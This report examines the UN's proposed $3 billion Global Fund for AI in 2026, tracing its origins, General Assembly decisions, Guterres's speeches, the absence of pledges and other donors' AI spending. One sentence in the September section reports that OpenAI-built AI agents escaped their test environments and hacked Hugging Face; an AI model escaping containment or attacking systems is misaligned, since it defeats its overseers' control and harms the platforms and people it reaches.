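# The UN's proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI: pledges and progress in 2026

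## What did Guterres ask for in New Delhi, and where did the idea come from?

The Global Fund for AI is a proposed UN-backed fund that would help developing countries gain the basic means to use and shape artificial intelligence. UN documents also call it the Global Fund on AI. It is unrelated to the health fund known as "the Global Fund", which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A group of expert advisers to the UN proposed the AI fund in September 2024. On 19 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres publicly appealed for $3 billion for the fund in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

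The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that began in 2023, and the first in the global South (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits*, 2026). Guterres argued in *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026) that without investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age". The fund was to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He did not explain the last phrase, but he probably meant the universities, young companies and research institutes that put the other three to use. UN officials call this kind of work AI capacity building and often shorten computing power to "compute".

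Guterres said the $3 billion was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of "a single tech company", which he did not name. This is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion a year, and there are few of them. He said that the businesses building AI would benefit too, but he did not ask any company or government for a particular amount.

In the same passage he welcomed a second scheme, a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. He said member states had responded to his call on the network, but for the fund he reported only a target.

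### Who could act on the appeal

A Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can propose, consult and appeal, but he cannot commit other people's money. The member states decide in the General Assembly whether to endorse a fund, and each government, foundation or company then decides whether to contribute. Because the plan relied on voluntary contributions, a government could vote for the fund without giving anything, and a foundation could be the first to give despite having no vote.

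Statements about money for such a fund can refer to different things. A pledge is a public promise of a stated sum to a named fund. A paid-in contribution is money that a donor has transferred. An in-kind contribution is computing time, training, data or expertise given instead of money. UN officials had a multi-partner trust fund in mind as a model. This is a UN account that pools several donors' money under one administrator and a steering committee. Guterres announced a target in New Delhi, and his speech named no donor, administrator or opening date.

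### The experts' recommendation of September 2024

Guterres set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations did not bind any government. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's 2024 report, recommends the fund as the fifth of its seven proposals, to "put a floor under the AI divide".

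The advisers wanted a floor, a minimum that would let a country understand what AI could do for its development, adapt models to local needs and take part in international projects. They did not promise equality, because they thought it unrealistic to offer poor countries the kind of compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

The advisers first argued that developing countries lack computing power. They found that none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters they counted as capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, and only one African country appeared among the top 300. They admitted that this ranking is a rough proxy, since most of the clusters on it lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. They also knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a language model.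 In a survey for the report in August 2024, about 70 experts rated the obstacles that poorer countries face in using AI. Weak technological and communications infrastructure ranked first, at 4.46 on a five-point scale, followed by lack of compute at 4.44. These are the opinions of a small group, but they are consistent with the cluster count.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence held that compute has no value without trained people and usable data. Data are as unevenly spread as hardware. In health care, a dozen organizations supply about half of the leading data sets, and all but two of them are North American. The exceptions are one European and one Asian organization. This is the reason for a single fund that covers people, machines and data, and it explains why the New Delhi list includes all three.

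The advisers gave examples of what the money might buy:

- a shared computing facility for training small and medium-sized models, of the sort that could help to train farmers in their own language;
- a "sandbox", meaning a protected test environment, where developers could adapt existing open models with their own local data;
- high-quality data sets for development goals that offer companies no commercial reason to collect them;
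- research, including work on linking scattered computers and models.

Developers would take turns on the shared machines and pay modest fees towards the running costs. Companies could contribute in kind, for example with computing time or training courses.

In their chapter on the fund, the advisers did not estimate what this would cost, writing only that "a relatively modest fund" could create a minimum of shared computing infrastructure. They said they approached the recommendation "with humility", given the market forces that decide who gets talent and compute and the geopolitical rivalry that hinders scientific cooperation. Elsewhere in the report, when discussing a possible AI agency with enforcement powers, they observed that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organization. The same reluctance could be an obstacle to a large fund.

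In a video message for the report's launch, Guterres backed all seven of its recommendations, including a "Global Fund on AI for the SDGs". The UN published the message as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone in Efforts to Ensure*. The SDGs are the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that UN members set themselves for 2030.

### From a request for options to a promise of consultations

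The member states accepted only some of the advisers' proposals. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. The Assembly had already addressed AI capacity building that July in *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). In the Compact it decided to create two of the bodies the advisers had proposed, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. It made no such decision about the fund and instead asked the Secretary-General for a paper.

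The request is in paragraph 63 of the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the Compact, reproduces the wording. Member states asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity building. The wording limited the commitment. Because the financing had to be voluntary, members could not be charged a compulsory fee. Guterres had to "take into account" the experts' recommendation of a fund when drawing up the options, but did not have to adopt it. The options also had to complement the UN's existing funding mechanisms. The Assembly would then consider them during its seventy-ninth session, which ended in September 2025. The same paragraph began by stressing investment "particularly from the private sector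 and philanthropy", so governments were looking to others for money from the start.

Guterres responded with a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, dated 2 July 2025. It proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, alongside several other ways of raising and coordinating money. The figure he used in New Delhi was thus the top of a range his own office had already published. The United Nations tracking page lists the task as completed because he submitted the report, which was all the Assembly had asked for.

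Guterres went further that autumn, at the New York meeting that launched the global dialogue. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, dates the launch to 25 September 2025. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, he promised to start consulting governments, partners and possible donors before long about setting up a "Global Fund for AI Capacity Development", a fourth name for the same idea.

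The fund was therefore already up for discussion five months before the New Delhi speech. Guterres did not mention the consultations or any results from them in that speech. UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* says he "renewed his call" for the fund, which fits this history better than calling it a new initiative.

### What the General Assembly had and had not decided

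Guterres told the summit that he was making his call "encouraged by the General Assembly". That description is defensible, because the Assembly had by then asked him for financing options with the fund in mind, taken note of his answer, and promised in general terms to see that money was found for AI in developing countries. But it had not approved or established the fund, endorsed the $3 billion target, or asked anyone to contribute.

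In August 2025, the UN General Assembly endorsed the *Sevilla Commitment*, the outcome of a UN conference on development finance in Seville. In it, governments promised to "ensure the mobilization of adequate financing" to help developing countries build AI capacity. No other text from these months went so far on funding, but it didn't specify an amount, set a deadline or create a fund.

A day later, on 26 August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the two bodies the Assembly had chosen in the Compact, a scientific panel of 40 members and an annual dialogue. The Assembly encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to support both with voluntary contributions, for instance by paying the travel costs of participants from developing countries. It made gaps in AI capacity a topic for the dialogue, "with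 a view to leveraging existing" UN and other mechanisms, and did not mention a new fund.

The Assembly addressed the financing report on 15 December 2025, two months before New Delhi, in the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025). The resolution "takes note" of the report and adds that the report took into account "the recommendation on a Global Fund on AI". In UN drafting, to take note of something signals neither approval nor disapproval. The Assembly used warmer language a few paragraphs earlier for the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, welcoming the bank's start of operations and inviting governments, foundations and companies to give money to it. Directly after the paragraph on the financing report, the Assembly returned to private and philanthropic investment and the use of existing mechanisms. The resolution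 passed by 181 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly voting record. The large majority is weak evidence of support for the fund, because the text covered the whole field of digital development and did not commit anyone to paying for the fund.

Two days later governments had another opportunity, as they concluded a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that dates from 2003. They adopted the result by consensus on 17 December, according to the *WSIS+20 Review* by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies. Global Partners Digital (2025), which followed the talks, reported a split over AI. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, wanted stronger commitments on capacity building and technology transfer. The European Union and others wanted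 to stay close to what the Compact already provided, and the final text largely followed their approach.

That winter, governments used the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* to encourage international partnerships on AI training, open models and compute. They asked a working group of UN agencies to map the UN's existing capacity-building schemes and fill gaps, including with a fellowship for government officials. They also invited the ITU to set up an internal task force, "within existing resources", on financing digital development as a whole. Its recommendations would reach member states in 2027.

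## What did the UN do about the fund during 2026?

After New Delhi, Guterres brought up the fund in Geneva and Shanghai in July, and again in Barbados in November. In July he twice promised to put forward recommendations for it. Web searches on 6 December 2026 found neither published recommendations nor a document number for them. The latest UN document they found on the fund was the July 2025 financing report. The searches did not cover the UN's own document system, so Guterres may have submitted a paper that they missed.

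### Between New Delhi and Geneva

The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). India hosted it outside the UN, so governments could support the fund politically there but could not open a UN account or make decisions for the General Assembly. Guterres therefore had to take the next step, having promised in September 2025 to consult member states and possible funders.

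It is unclear how far he got with the consultations. He did not mention them in his July speeches or name any government, foundation or company that had taken part. He may still have held them, since donors often discuss a contribution in private before they announce it. But if he had won over a large donor, he would have had good reason to tell the governments whose support he was seeking.

The UN did consult publicly before July on a related matter, the agenda of the Assembly's new annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society to comment on its themes, according to the UN's website for the meeting, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The fund would have fitted under one proposed theme, "Bridging AI divides", but the organisers limited that theme to topics the Assembly had already set.

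### Geneva, 6–7 July

The first session of the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants to Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres opened it with four priorities: safety, red lines to protect human rights, capacity, and transparency about AI's use of energy and water. The fund came under capacity. Private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, Guterres said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, and public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. The full $3 billion would equal about 0.6 per cent of that private investment, though the two differ in kind because companies build data centres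 to earn a return.

He then said he would "shortly submit to the General Assembly" his recommendations for the fund, and told member states to "back the Fund". This was more definite than his appeal in New Delhi because he promised a document and named the body that would receive it. When he asked for their support, governments could not yet read how the fund would work. He would presumably use the recommendations to choose among the options in his 2025 financing report and ask the Assembly to endorse a particular design.

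Guterres neither confirmed nor withdrew the $3 billion target in July. He gave no figure for the fund in Geneva or in Shanghai eleven days later. He may have wanted to leave the amount to the recommendations, or he may have been short of time, since the speeches also covered child safety and military AI.

In its *Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation whose members are developing-country governments, asked for better access to financing for AI infrastructure, "including through the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". This was second on its list of actions, after giving developing countries more control over the national data that companies use to train AI. Its members are likely recipients of the money, so the statement is better evidence of demand for the fund than of anyone's willingness to pay for it.

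The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of the two days. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI could do much for development, provided that countries build capacity as well as gain access. Another was that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The co-chairs also mentioned sustained investment in connection with these gaps. Governments that agree on these points can still disagree about whether the money should pass through a UN fund, a development bank or their own aid agencies. The summary was the co-chairs' own account, so it did not commit any government to paying.

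### Shanghai, 17 July

Guterres repeated his promise at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, saying he would "soon put forward recommendations for a Global Fund for AI" (*Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026). This time he did not say who would receive them. A UN News report, carried by Global Issues as *AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026), treated the promise as an announcement, although he had said much the same in Geneva. He didn't set a date either time.

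He told his hosts that China had "an essential role to play" and called its strategy of releasing open AI models an enormous success. He said developing countries needed open models they could adapt, computing power they could afford, and training. He asked for "full support" for both the fund and the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China had already joined, but he did not ask China for a specific sum.

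### The Global Network

The network is meant to link centres that governments nominate at Guterres's invitation. The High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a similar network in 2024, along with the fund. In Geneva, Guterres said the network would build on existing initiatives, share knowledge, promote cooperation and widen access to capacity building, above all for developing countries. More than 20 of the UN's 193 member states had nominated centres by then. China is the only one he named in the July speeches.

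He did not explain in either speech what a nomination commits a country to. He mentioned no fee, no minimum budget, and no number of people a centre must train or hours of computing time it must share. A government could presumably nominate a university institute it already funds, without spending more.

If such a centre later trained officials from abroad or lent them computing time, its government would be making an in-kind contribution to AI capacity building. The centre's budget would remain with that government, and a fund manager could not spend it on, say, a language data set in another country. The nominations therefore do not count towards the $3 billion.

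The network may have moved faster partly because it costs governments less. A ministry can nominate a centre by letter, but to pay into a fund it needs money in its budget and often its parliament's approval. The network could still help the fund, which would need competent institutions to carry out the work it paid for.

### September in New York

Safety dominated much of the discussion of AI by the time world leaders gathered for the Assembly's annual debate in September. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 16 September Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", according to Global Issues' *AI,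 climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

On 21 September the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which the UN had put in charge of the financing options, held its yearly Digital Cooperation Day. The day's three themes were science, policy and capacity, and Vilas Dhar, head of the private Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, was to introduce the capacity theme. The office's programme, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, also announced the Blueprint for National AI Strategies, a new interactive platform that guides a government from the decision to write an AI strategy to a finished plan with costs.

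Lesotho was the first country to use the Blueprint, starting with the question of how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. A government with a costed plan knows how much money it lacks, which would be useful when applying to a fund, but the Blueprint does not provide the money. The organisers did not mention the Global Fund for AI in their descriptions of the opening session and the launch.

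Guterres gave his last address to the Assembly the next day. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, summarized it for Reuters as an appeal to regulate AI, end wars, focus on climate change and overhaul the UN's institutions. Money for AI in developing countries was evidently not a main theme, though Guterres may have mentioned it.

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, and equitable access was a recurring concern. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, governments were working on AI at three levels: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to every country. The fund depends mostly on the UN processes, and at a Security Council meeting on 23 September the United States warned against any drift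 towards global governance of AI.

The General Assembly usually adopts a resolution on digital technologies and development at the end of each year, and it could use the 2026 resolution to take a position on the fund. If it follows the same calendar as in 2025, the final vote will be in mid-December.

### Bridgetown, 23 November

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. About 150 participants were expected. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome but hoped for pledges and calls to action, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres used the meeting mainly to call on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

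According to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, Guterres said in his opening remarks that countries' ability to manage AI risks "remains deeply unequal", and he "has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building" to narrow that gap. The report covers the fund only briefly and mentions no sum, document or decision. If Guterres had published his recommendations by then, the UN's own news service would have had an obvious reason to refer to them. Their absence is weak evidence that he had not, since a short news report leaves out a great deal.

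The argument for the fund had also changed. In February Guterres had presented it mainly as a way to keep poor countries from missing the benefits of AI. In Bridgetown the report linked the fund to those countries' ability to protect themselves. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, had said that many countries cannot test models that others have developed or respond when something goes wrong. He cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. On the eve of the summit, the UN's scientific panel on AI had published a brief on capacity building that encouraged countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

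This argument may appeal to donors who care more about security than development, because an attack that starts in a poorly defended country can spread to others. It could also lead them to pay only for testing and cyber defence, a much narrower purpose than the skills, data and computing power Guterres had listed in New Delhi.

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together provide a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's expert advisers had wanted a global fund to pay for much the same thing. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua did not link either proposal to the fund.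 Donors could follow both without paying into a UN fund, for example by giving directly to a regional computing centre.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. They report that public hearings began on 21 April with four candidates. Guterres had not yet promised recommendations for the fund by then, so the candidates could respond to his appeal and the 2025 options, but not to a detailed proposal.

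The next Secretary-General will probably be free to drop the idea. Guterres seems to have promised the recommendations on his own initiative, beyond what the Assembly had requested, so a successor who never produced them would not be defying a resolution. Guterres can limit that freedom by submitting them before he leaves office, because member states could then take them up regardless of who succeeds him.

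The new Secretary-General will also inherit the call for an AI risk framework, with its one-year deadline, and may find it easier to interest governments in the framework than in a fund that needs their money. The second session of the Global Dialogue will be an early opportunity to revive the fund proposal. It is due in New York in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

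## Who pledged money, and how much had been raised by December 2026?

General web searches on 6 December 2026 found no public pledge of money to the Global Fund for AI from any government, company, foundation or development bank. The known total was therefore zero, against a target of $3 billion. The searches did not check each possible donor's announcements individually, so they could have missed a small pledge. A donor may also have made Guterres a private offer.

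The searches found no announcement of a large public pledge to the AI fund. Such a pledge would have been hard to miss, because donors and UN agencies advertise big gifts. For example, when the United Kingdom promised $337.8 million for reproductive health in September 2026, during the week of the General Assembly's annual debate, *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) reported the sum, the minister who announced it and the UN programme that would get most of the money.

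The Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November was probably the best occasion for a late pledge. UN officials expected pledges there and had planned a roundtable on access to AI and on its coverage of the world's languages. Neither allAfrica nor Xinhua reported a sum from any donor afterwards.

### Governments

The South Centre expressed the clearest support for the fund, calling on governments in July to establish it. In the same statement, it asked for a move from declarations of intent to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", but it did not offer money or say who should provide it.

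**The European Union and its members.** European governments supported the fund's aims at most, and the searches found no statement on the fund itself from the EU or any member government. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that Finland's ministry of transport and communications said after Bridgetown that the world should pay more attention to spreading AI's benefits evenly. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, also linked the summit to a call by Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced AI models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed that call, Global Issues reported. French President Emmanuel Macron promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security in a video message to the summit. Both calls are about safety, and signing either does not pledge money to the fund.

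**The United Kingdom.** The searches found no British statement on the AI fund. The health pledge, equal to about 11 per cent of the AI fund's target, shows that the British government was still willing to put a large sum through a UN agency in 2026. Most of the pledge will go to a programme that already supplies contraceptives and maternal medicines in 54 countries, whereas the AI fund had no existing programme.

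**Japan and South Korea.** The searches found nothing from either government supporting or opposing the fund. They were more likely to miss an announcement in Japanese or Korean than one in English.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are plausible donors because both have paid into an older UN fund for digital cooperation, described below. However, the searches found no pledge from either country to the AI fund.

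**China.** China has nominated a centre for the UN's capacity-building network, but no Chinese pledge to the fund is on record.

**India.** Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Guterres around the New Delhi summit, but the searches found no Indian contribution.

**The United States.** The searches found no American statement on the fund, but a pledge from this administration would be a surprise because the United States has opposed related UN work. *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. That vote does not rule out a contribution to the fund, and the United States did plan to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, so it had not withdrawn from these meetings altogether.

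### Companies, foundations and development banks

Technology companies were an obvious group to ask for money, since Guterres had compared the target to one company's revenue. The searches found no company that offered any. The most relevant statement from a company was a video message to the Bridgetown summit by Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft. He said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, but in allAfrica's report he neither mentions the fund nor offers a contribution. Microsoft sells AI services and so has a commercial interest in their spread, which makes his remark weak evidence that it wants to pay for public computing centres.

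UN officials may not have pressed companies hard in public. Five days after the New Delhi speech, Cheney published an interview with Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Gill said one of his goals for the year was to work with the private sector to understand how companies apply AI governance day to day. The article does not mention the fund, but it is a short summary of a podcast, and Gill may have discussed funding elsewhere.

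The Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, both paid into the UN's older digital fund in 2025. Neither appears to have pledged anything to the AI fund, although the Gates Foundation was supporting AI in developing countries through other channels.

Other philanthropic donors started their own funds. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker, launched a fund to help poorer countries adapt their health systems as aid declines. It expects to recommend at least $165 million in grants over three years, Cullinan reported. A foundation with its own fund can choose the grants itself and does not have to wait for UN member states to agree on a design.

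Development banks would probably take part by financing projects alongside the fund. Guterres listed such arrangements as one option in his 2025 financing report, according to Digital Watch. The searches found no bank that had agreed to one.

### Could the fund have accepted a payment?

The fund does not seem to have been legally established by early December 2026. The UN News report on Bridgetown that allAfrica carried still treated it as a proposal. Searches found no founding document, administrator, steering committee or bank account.

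They did not cover the list of funds kept by the UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, the part of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) that manages pooled money for UN agencies. The office would be the natural place for an account of this kind, and it could have registered one without any press coverage. But an empty account would not change the total raised, and it would be odd for UN News to call a fund "proposed" after it had opened.

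If the fund had no account, governments could not pay into it, which could explain why nobody had. It explains the lack of pledges less well, because a donor can promise a sum on condition that the UN sets up the fund in an acceptable form. An early promise of that kind might have helped Guterres persuade others.

Using the UN's older digital fund would have been a quicker way to collect the money. That fund is divided into "windows", separate pots for different purposes, and UN officials could perhaps have added one for AI capacity building. Its report for 2025 lists five windows, including one for AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions for AI, but none for the skills, data and computing power that Guterres wanted to finance.

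### The Digital Cooperation Fund

That older fund is the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, launched in 2023. It is easy to confuse with the Global Fund for AI because it is a UN trust fund, it deals partly with AI, and Gill chairs its steering committee. Donors had given it a total of $8.58 million by the end of 2025, according to the Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $3 billion proposed for the Global Fund for AI.

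The accounts give each donor's payments in US dollars:

| Donor | To end of 2024 | In 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gates Foundation | 1,250,000 | 750,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Global Impact | 1,175,200 | 0 | 1,175,200 |
| Netherlands | 1,081,081 | 0 | 1,081,081 |
| Switzerland | 509,480 | 270,417 | 779,897 |
| Germany | 753,086 | 0 | 753,086 |
| Omidyar Network | 350,000 | 400,000 | 750,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 648,000 | 0 | 648,000 |
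| Finland | 545,292 | 0 | 545,292 |
| United Arab Emirates | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Italy | 217,700 | 0 | 217,700 |
| Singapore | 110,000 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Czech Republic | 19,880 | 0 | 19,880 |
| **All donors** | **7,159,718** | **1,420,417** | **8,580,135** |

Global Impact is an American charity that passed on money from Co-Develop, a philanthropic fund for public digital systems. Nine governments gave a little over half of the total, and the three private donors gave the rest. No technology company gave money, and neither did the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea.

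Contributions fell sharply in 2025, to $1.42 million from only three donors. The Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network gave about four-fifths of it, and Switzerland, the only government to contribute, gave the rest. The fund passed $2.88 million to UN organisations for their projects, about twice what it received, and its balance dropped from $4.39 million to $3.09 million. So even a small UN fund with an administrator and published accounts was struggling to keep its donors interested before Guterres spoke in New Delhi.

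The money also paid for different things. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) describes four active windows:

- AI governance, where the money kept experts and governments engaged until the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025;
- digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments, where UN staff wrote safeguards that nine countries were applying and 16 more had asked for help with;
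- global digital cooperation, including liaison between UN offices in Geneva and New York and a network of mayors;
- open-source software, including a week of events that drew more than 1,000 people from 75 countries.

This is mostly drafting, coordinating and convening. A contribution to the AI governance window might help a delegate from a poor country attend the Dialogue, but it would not give a university there any computing time.

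Donors do not seem to have added much in early 2026. The Digital Cooperation Fund reported total commitments of $8.6 million as of March, which equals the rounded amount donors had paid in by the end of December 2025. Because of the rounding, the March total could include at most about $70,000 of new money. The searches found no figure for the fund's receipts after March, so the total may have risen since.

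For 2026, the existing fund sought $4 million for its work on digital public infrastructure alone, nearly three times what donors had given it for all purposes the year before. It was also raising money for the scientific panel and for participants from developing countries to travel to the Dialogue. Donors interested in the UN's work on AI could therefore already give to several efforts that cost much less than the fund Guterres proposed.

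### Other money with a similar name

News reports of pledges to "the Global Fund" usually refer to the health fund, which was raising money in the same months. It had a funding gap of $5.36 billion in October 2026, according to *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). That gap was nearly twice the AI fund's target, so mistakenly counting even a small part of the health fund's receipts would badly distort the total. The headline *Global Fund Board Approves New Financing Mechanism to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (The Global Fund, 2026) also refers to the health fund, though some of its wording would suit the AI proposal.

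Google's Global AI Opportunity Fund does not count towards the UN's target, though it is also likely to be included by mistake. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the fund at a UN summit in New York in September 2024, 17 months before the New Delhi speech. The Decoder, a technology news site, put it at $120 million. The money is for AI training in local languages, which is close to one of Guterres's aims, but Google set up the fund itself and works through non-profit organisations.

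The UN climate conference in Turkey, COP31, produced the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* in November 2026. The pledge is open to governments, companies, banks and others, and its signatories recognise that developing countries need finance, data and computing capacity to use AI against climate change. It describes its objectives as voluntary and says they "create no new obligations". Signing it does not commit a government or company to pay a stated sum into the Global Fund for AI.

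## Which other donors paid for AI in developing countries?

The UN fund attracted no known pledge, but other donors promised billions of dollars for AI in developing countries through their own programmes. The Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each committed $1 billion, and Microsoft expects to invest $50 billion by 2030, much of it in commercial data centres. The backers of two African schemes have set targets of $10 billion and $60 billion but still have to raise the money. Most of these donors concentrate on Africa or big markets such as India, and few pay for the basic national capacity that Guterres had in mind.

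### The Gates Foundation's $1 billion

On 15 September 2026 the Gates Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, a third of what Guterres had sought for the Global Fund. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the sum to grow, according to Bishop's *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026). The money will go to partners that already work in the field, allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports. Most of it will probably be grants, the foundation's usual method, but the foundation did not say how it would divide the money among grants, contracts and investments.

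The foundation published a rough split by field. Education and health care get about $400 million each, and agriculture gets about $100 million. About $100 million also goes to what it calls the digital foundation for AI, which includes data sets in languages that current tools handle badly. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) gives examples of what the partners are building: a tool that helps teachers rework lessons around the ideas their classes understood least, another that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms, and an app that advises farmers on weather, pests and fertiliser.

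Some of the money will stay in the United States, because the education share also covers American classrooms. The foundation did not say how much. If half of that share stayed there, about $800 million would be left for everything else. Part of the health money will pay for discovering drugs and vaccines, which could greatly help poor countries even if the research happens elsewhere.

Suzman told Pollard that the total was a "tiny proportion" of what technology giants spend on their commercial products, and told Bishop that savings from AI could not make up for the billions governments had cut from global health. The foundation was talking to the big AI companies about what their technical resources could add and where their leaders might put the fortunes they expect to make.

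Two AI companies had already joined the Gates Foundation in smaller programmes. Anthropic and the foundation promised $200 million over four years for health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic joins Gates Foundation on $200m health AI pledge*. About half of that is Anthropic's staff time and credits for using its Claude models, so the cash is closer to $100 million. OpenAI and the foundation are committing up to $50 million in funding, technology and technical help to Horizon1000, a programme that aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics by 2028, GeekWire reported. It began in Rwanda, and Suzman said other African countries would follow soon. The foundation may be counting its share of both programmes towards the $1 billion, so adding the three sums could count some money twice.

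The foundation's smallest AI grants are closer to the UN's idea of capacity. The Gates Foundation's *Making AI work for more people* (2026) reports that nearly 50 projects are receiving up to $100,000 each from a $5 million round for local innovators. The foundation also backs LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million funding call for African-language data and models, which it leads with Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. The British government also supports the call.

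### Two African targets

The African Development Bank, which lends to governments and companies across the continent, launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative with UNDP at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, nine days before Guterres spoke in New Delhi. The partners hoped to mobilise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). They did not have the $10 billion at launch. The Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) lists the event as a "co-design launch", meaning the partners still had to work out the scheme with private companies.

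The partners were still working on the initiative in October, when a UNDP delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery". By then they had settled on three steps for each country: analyse where AI could raise productivity, prepare public and private projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together to pay for them. They planned to start in five unnamed countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. UNDP (2026) reported that they were still inviting governments, development banks, investors and foundations to join.

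The partners now spoke of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years. They argued that Africa's governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital for energy, data and skills, and that it needs "a shared focus". On that reading, some of the $10 billion would be money that investors would have spent anyway, steered towards better projects. That could be useful, but it would not be $10 billion of new aid. The jobs estimate had also fallen to 25 million, which suggests that the February figures were provisional.

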